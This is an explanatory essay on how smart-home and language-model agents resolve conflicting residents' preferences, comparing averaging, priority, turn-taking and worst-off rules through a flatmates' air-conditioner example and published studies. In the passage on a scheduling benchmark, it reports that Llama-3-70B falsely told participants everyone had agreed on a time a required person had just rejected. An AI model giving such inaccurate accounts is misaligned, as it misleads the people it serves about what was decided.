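In the student room, the air conditioner's only declared property is temperature, so Solomon would not mediate over its noise. Omar would also have trouble objecting, because Solomon discards goals from people without permission to control a zone. This rule sensibly stops strangers from changing a room's temperature, but if only Mia may set goals for her bedroom, it would also invalidate Omar's request to keep her air conditioner quiet, even though he hears the noise.

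An administrator could protect Omar better by setting a policy that uses sensor readings to cap the noise in his bedroom at night, whether or not he had ever used the system. But in many homes the administrator would be whoever installed the devices, and in this flat that could be Mia.

### Preferences inferred from past use

Chaki and Bouguettaya (2021), in *Dynamic Conflict Resolution of IoT Services in Smart Homes*, infer each resident's preferences from how often they used a device in the past. A resident's preference score for a television channel is the number of times they watched it, with each viewing weighted by how closely its time overlaps with the current conflict. For example, a resident who watched channel 1 during the same half hour as the conflict 19 times, and once at a time with an overlap of 0.44, scores 19 + 0.44 = 19.44.

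In one example, at eight in the evening, resident 1 asks for channel 3, resident 2 for channel 2 and resident 3 for channel 5. Three standard methods of combining the residents' scores for each channel are to take the average, the lowest score ("least misery") or the highest score ("most pleasure").

| Channel | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Average | Least misery | Most pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
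| 1 | 19.44 | 20.00 | 16.08 | **18.51** | **16.08** | **20.00** |
| 2 | 14.48 | 17.20 | 14.12 | 15.27 | 14.12 | 17.20 |
| 3 | 15.20 | 14.52 | 14.40 | 14.71 | 14.40 | 15.20 |
| 5 | 11.04 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 17.01 | 11.04 | **20.00** |

Chaki and Bouguettaya give the least-misery score for channel 3 as 15.20, but it is 14.40 when calculated from their own figures. The ranking is the same either way. They leave channel 4 out of the table, and it scores poorly under all three methods.

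These methods all put channel 1 first, although the most pleasure method ties it with channel 5. Chaki and Bouguettaya object that nobody asked for channel 1 tonight, so their own method combines past scores with current requests. It uses singular value decomposition, which reduces a table of numbers to its main patterns, to compute an ideal set of scores for the group, here (13.6, 17.5, 16.1). It then finds the channel whose real scores are closest to these, which is channel 2, at a distance of 2.19. Channel 3 is next, at 3.81.

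This choice is hard to justify from the scores alone, because all three residents have higher scores for channel 1 than for channel 2. The method treats a channel as a bad match if people like it more than the "ideal". It makes sense only if tonight's requests contain information that the history doesn't.

To test the method, Chaki and Bouguettaya merged two months of records from four people who lived alone and assigned television channels at random. They also used film ratings from 602 people in 290 households, treating films as channels. Their method achieved higher satisfaction scores than the three standard methods for every group size, but fairness fell as groups grew. Satisfaction was computed from the preference scores, and nobody in the study experienced the method's decisions. The randomly assigned channels also don't reflect anyone's taste.

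### The objection that heavy users win

Learning from past use favours whoever controls the devices most. Suppose Mia has run the air conditioner on 60 nights and Omar has gone into her room and switched it off twice. If all these times overlap fully with tonight's conflict, "on" scores 60 for Mia and "off" scores 2 for Omar. Averaged over the two people, "on" scores 30 and "off" scores 1, so the agent runs the air conditioner. If the agent records its own commands as Mia's, this adds another night to her log.

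Residents have complained of similar treatment. *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) reports interviews in which one adult said of a home assistant that "it always answers my wife first", and a child said that it had listened only to the father when the family planned a film night. The study is small, and individual complaints don't measure how assistants behave. Both people had at least made requests, which Omar may never do.

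Frequent use is evidence of how much someone cares, so Mia's 60 nights suggest that cooling matters to her. Omar's two interventions are much weaker evidence that quiet doesn't matter to him, because he may have no access to the controls or may want to avoid an argument.

A designer can also divide each person's scores by that person's total. Mia and Omar would then each have a score of 1 for their preferred choice, and the two choices would have the same average. This removes the advantage of heavy use, but Omar's score is based on two events, and a resident with no events has no score. Chaki and Bouguettaya's method gives each current request equal weight, which also reduces the bias, but Omar makes no requests while he is asleep.

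The most convincing reply is for the agent to stop relying on logs to learn the preferences of people who rarely use the devices. When someone installs an air conditioner, the agent can ask everyone who sleeps nearby for a noise limit. For anyone who hasn't answered, it can start from a general standard, such as the WHO's 30 decibels for bedrooms at night. The agent would store this limit with the bedroom rather than a user account, so it would also protect guests.

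### Language models serving several users

A language-model agent could in principle consider both residents without a special framework. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well 26 models serve several people at once. The scenarios come from offices, not homes, and cover three kinds of task:

- In instruction following, users with different levels of authority make requests, some of which conflict. One measure is whether the model accepts the right requests, and another is whether it carries them out.
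- In access control, the model guards confidential information. It has to refuse unauthorised users, some of whom try to trick it, and still help authorised ones.
- In meeting coordination, the model has to find a time that suits every required participant, and in half the cases it has to ask for details that people haven't volunteered.

The scores below are out of 100:

| Model | Accepting the right requests | Carrying them out | Refusing unauthorised users | Helping authorised users | Scheduling meetings |
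|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Conflict between users made nearly all the models worse at carrying out instructions. Claude-Haiku-4.5's score fell from 86% to 62%, while GLM-5.3's fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%.

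Scheduling is the closest of these tasks to Mia and Omar's problem, because nobody outranks anyone else and the model has to find out what people haven't told it. In one failed conversation, Llama-3-70B wrote that everyone had agreed on a time that a required participant had just ruled out. When the researchers kept the constraints the same but let a single organiser speak for all the participants, the success rates of four models rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of separate people.

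Yang and colleagues suggest that models without a clear rule for conflicts may favour assertive wording, frequent roles or dominant accounts of a situation. In a home, this would help the resident who complains most forcefully. They did not test this conjecture directly. The nearest evidence comes from a test in which the most junior job titles had the highest stated authority. Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests it relied partly on the titles. Three other models showed no significant change.

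The order of the text can matter too. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) put conflicting instructions in a single message and found that, of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first. Its instructions came from sources such as a system prompt or a tool, not from residents. But the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested also combine all users' text under one user role. A home agent that always lists Mia's preferences first could therefore give her an unintended advantage.

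*Harness-MU* (2026) avoids this uncertainty with a fixed ranking of users. Its mediator always follows the highest-ranked user and follows others only where their requests are compatible. If Mia ranked first as the account owner, Omar would get quiet only when it didn't interfere with her cooling. Yang and colleagues use a hierarchy in their test, but they warn against treating it as a recommendation and argue that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions.

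Chandra and Navneet set up a scenario in which family members made competing requests at midnight. A child wanted to play, one adult wanted to celebrate, another wanted quiet, and an older relative wanted the television, lights and music off. They report that their model gave everyone a considerate reply, but this doesn't show whose request the home would have carried out.

### Who loses under each rule

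Suppose Mia and Omar each rate their discomfort from 0 (none) to 10 (unable to sleep) for four options. All the figures are invented:

| Option | Mia's room | Noise at Omar's bed | Mia's discomfort | Omar's discomfort | Average | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner on high | 23 °C | 42 dB | 0 | 7 | **3.5** | 7 |
| Quiet mode | 26 °C | 36 dB | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | **5** |
| Fan | 28 °C | 32 dB | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
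| Nothing | 30 °C | 28 dB | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 10 |

Averaging chooses the air conditioner on high, and Omar loses out every night. The argument for averaging is that it produces the least discomfort overall, but the result depends on how people use the scale. If the agent stretches Omar's ratings so that his worst option also counts as 10, the average discomfort becomes 5.0 for high, 4.6 for quiet mode, 4.7 for the fan and 5.0 for nothing, so averaging chooses quiet mode instead.

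Under priority by role, the agent gives Mia full cooling if she ranks higher, for example as the leaseholder, and gives Omar silence if he ranks higher. The lower-ranked person has the worst possible night every time. Priority suits cases where one person has a much stronger claim, such as an illness that makes heat dangerous, but owning the account is a poor reason to put one person's preference ahead of another's sleep.

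If they take turns, with full cooling for Mia one night and silence for Omar the next, Mia's discomfort averages 5 and Omar's 3.5. Quiet mode every night would be just as good for Mia and better for Omar. But when they take turns, nobody has to compare their discomfort, and neither can gain by exaggerating. Children in a workshop run by Chandra and Navneet emphasised fair turn-taking.

Protecting the worst-off person means choosing the option with the lowest figure in the last column, which is quiet mode. Mia gives up the most, going from 0 to 5, but nobody ends up above 5. People can exploit this rule by exaggerating. If Omar claimed that the high setting was a 10 for him and quiet mode a 9, the agent would switch to the fan and leave Mia at 8.

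An agent can also adjust how much weight it gives each person's preference according to whose preferences have recently gone unmet. *FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) tested this in a simulated house where three people in separate rooms shared one heating and cooling system. The controller tracked how often the temperature setting came within 2.5 degrees of what each person wanted and adjusted the weights accordingly. Differences in satisfaction between the rooms were 94.0% smaller than when the controller averaged the three preferences, and 97.5% smaller than when people took turns getting their preferred setting. However, average satisfaction was lower than with turns, which always gave someone exactly the temperature they wanted. Taking equal turns still left satisfaction unequal because one person's preferred setting could also suit another.

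With Mia and Omar, a small adjustment would be enough. If the agent multiplied Omar's discomfort by any factor between 1.25 and 1.5 after a few bad nights, it would choose quiet mode when averaging. But it would have to know that his nights had been bad.

A noise limit at Omar's bed requires less information and makes the choice of rule less important. A limit of 40 decibels rules out running the air conditioner on high, and both averaging and protecting the worst-off person then lead to quiet mode. A limit of 30 decibels would leave Mia at 30 °C with nothing running, so a strict limit can move the harm from one bedroom to the other. Before enforcing a strict limit, the agent should look for options that avoid harming either person, such as cooling Mia's room before Omar goes to bed.
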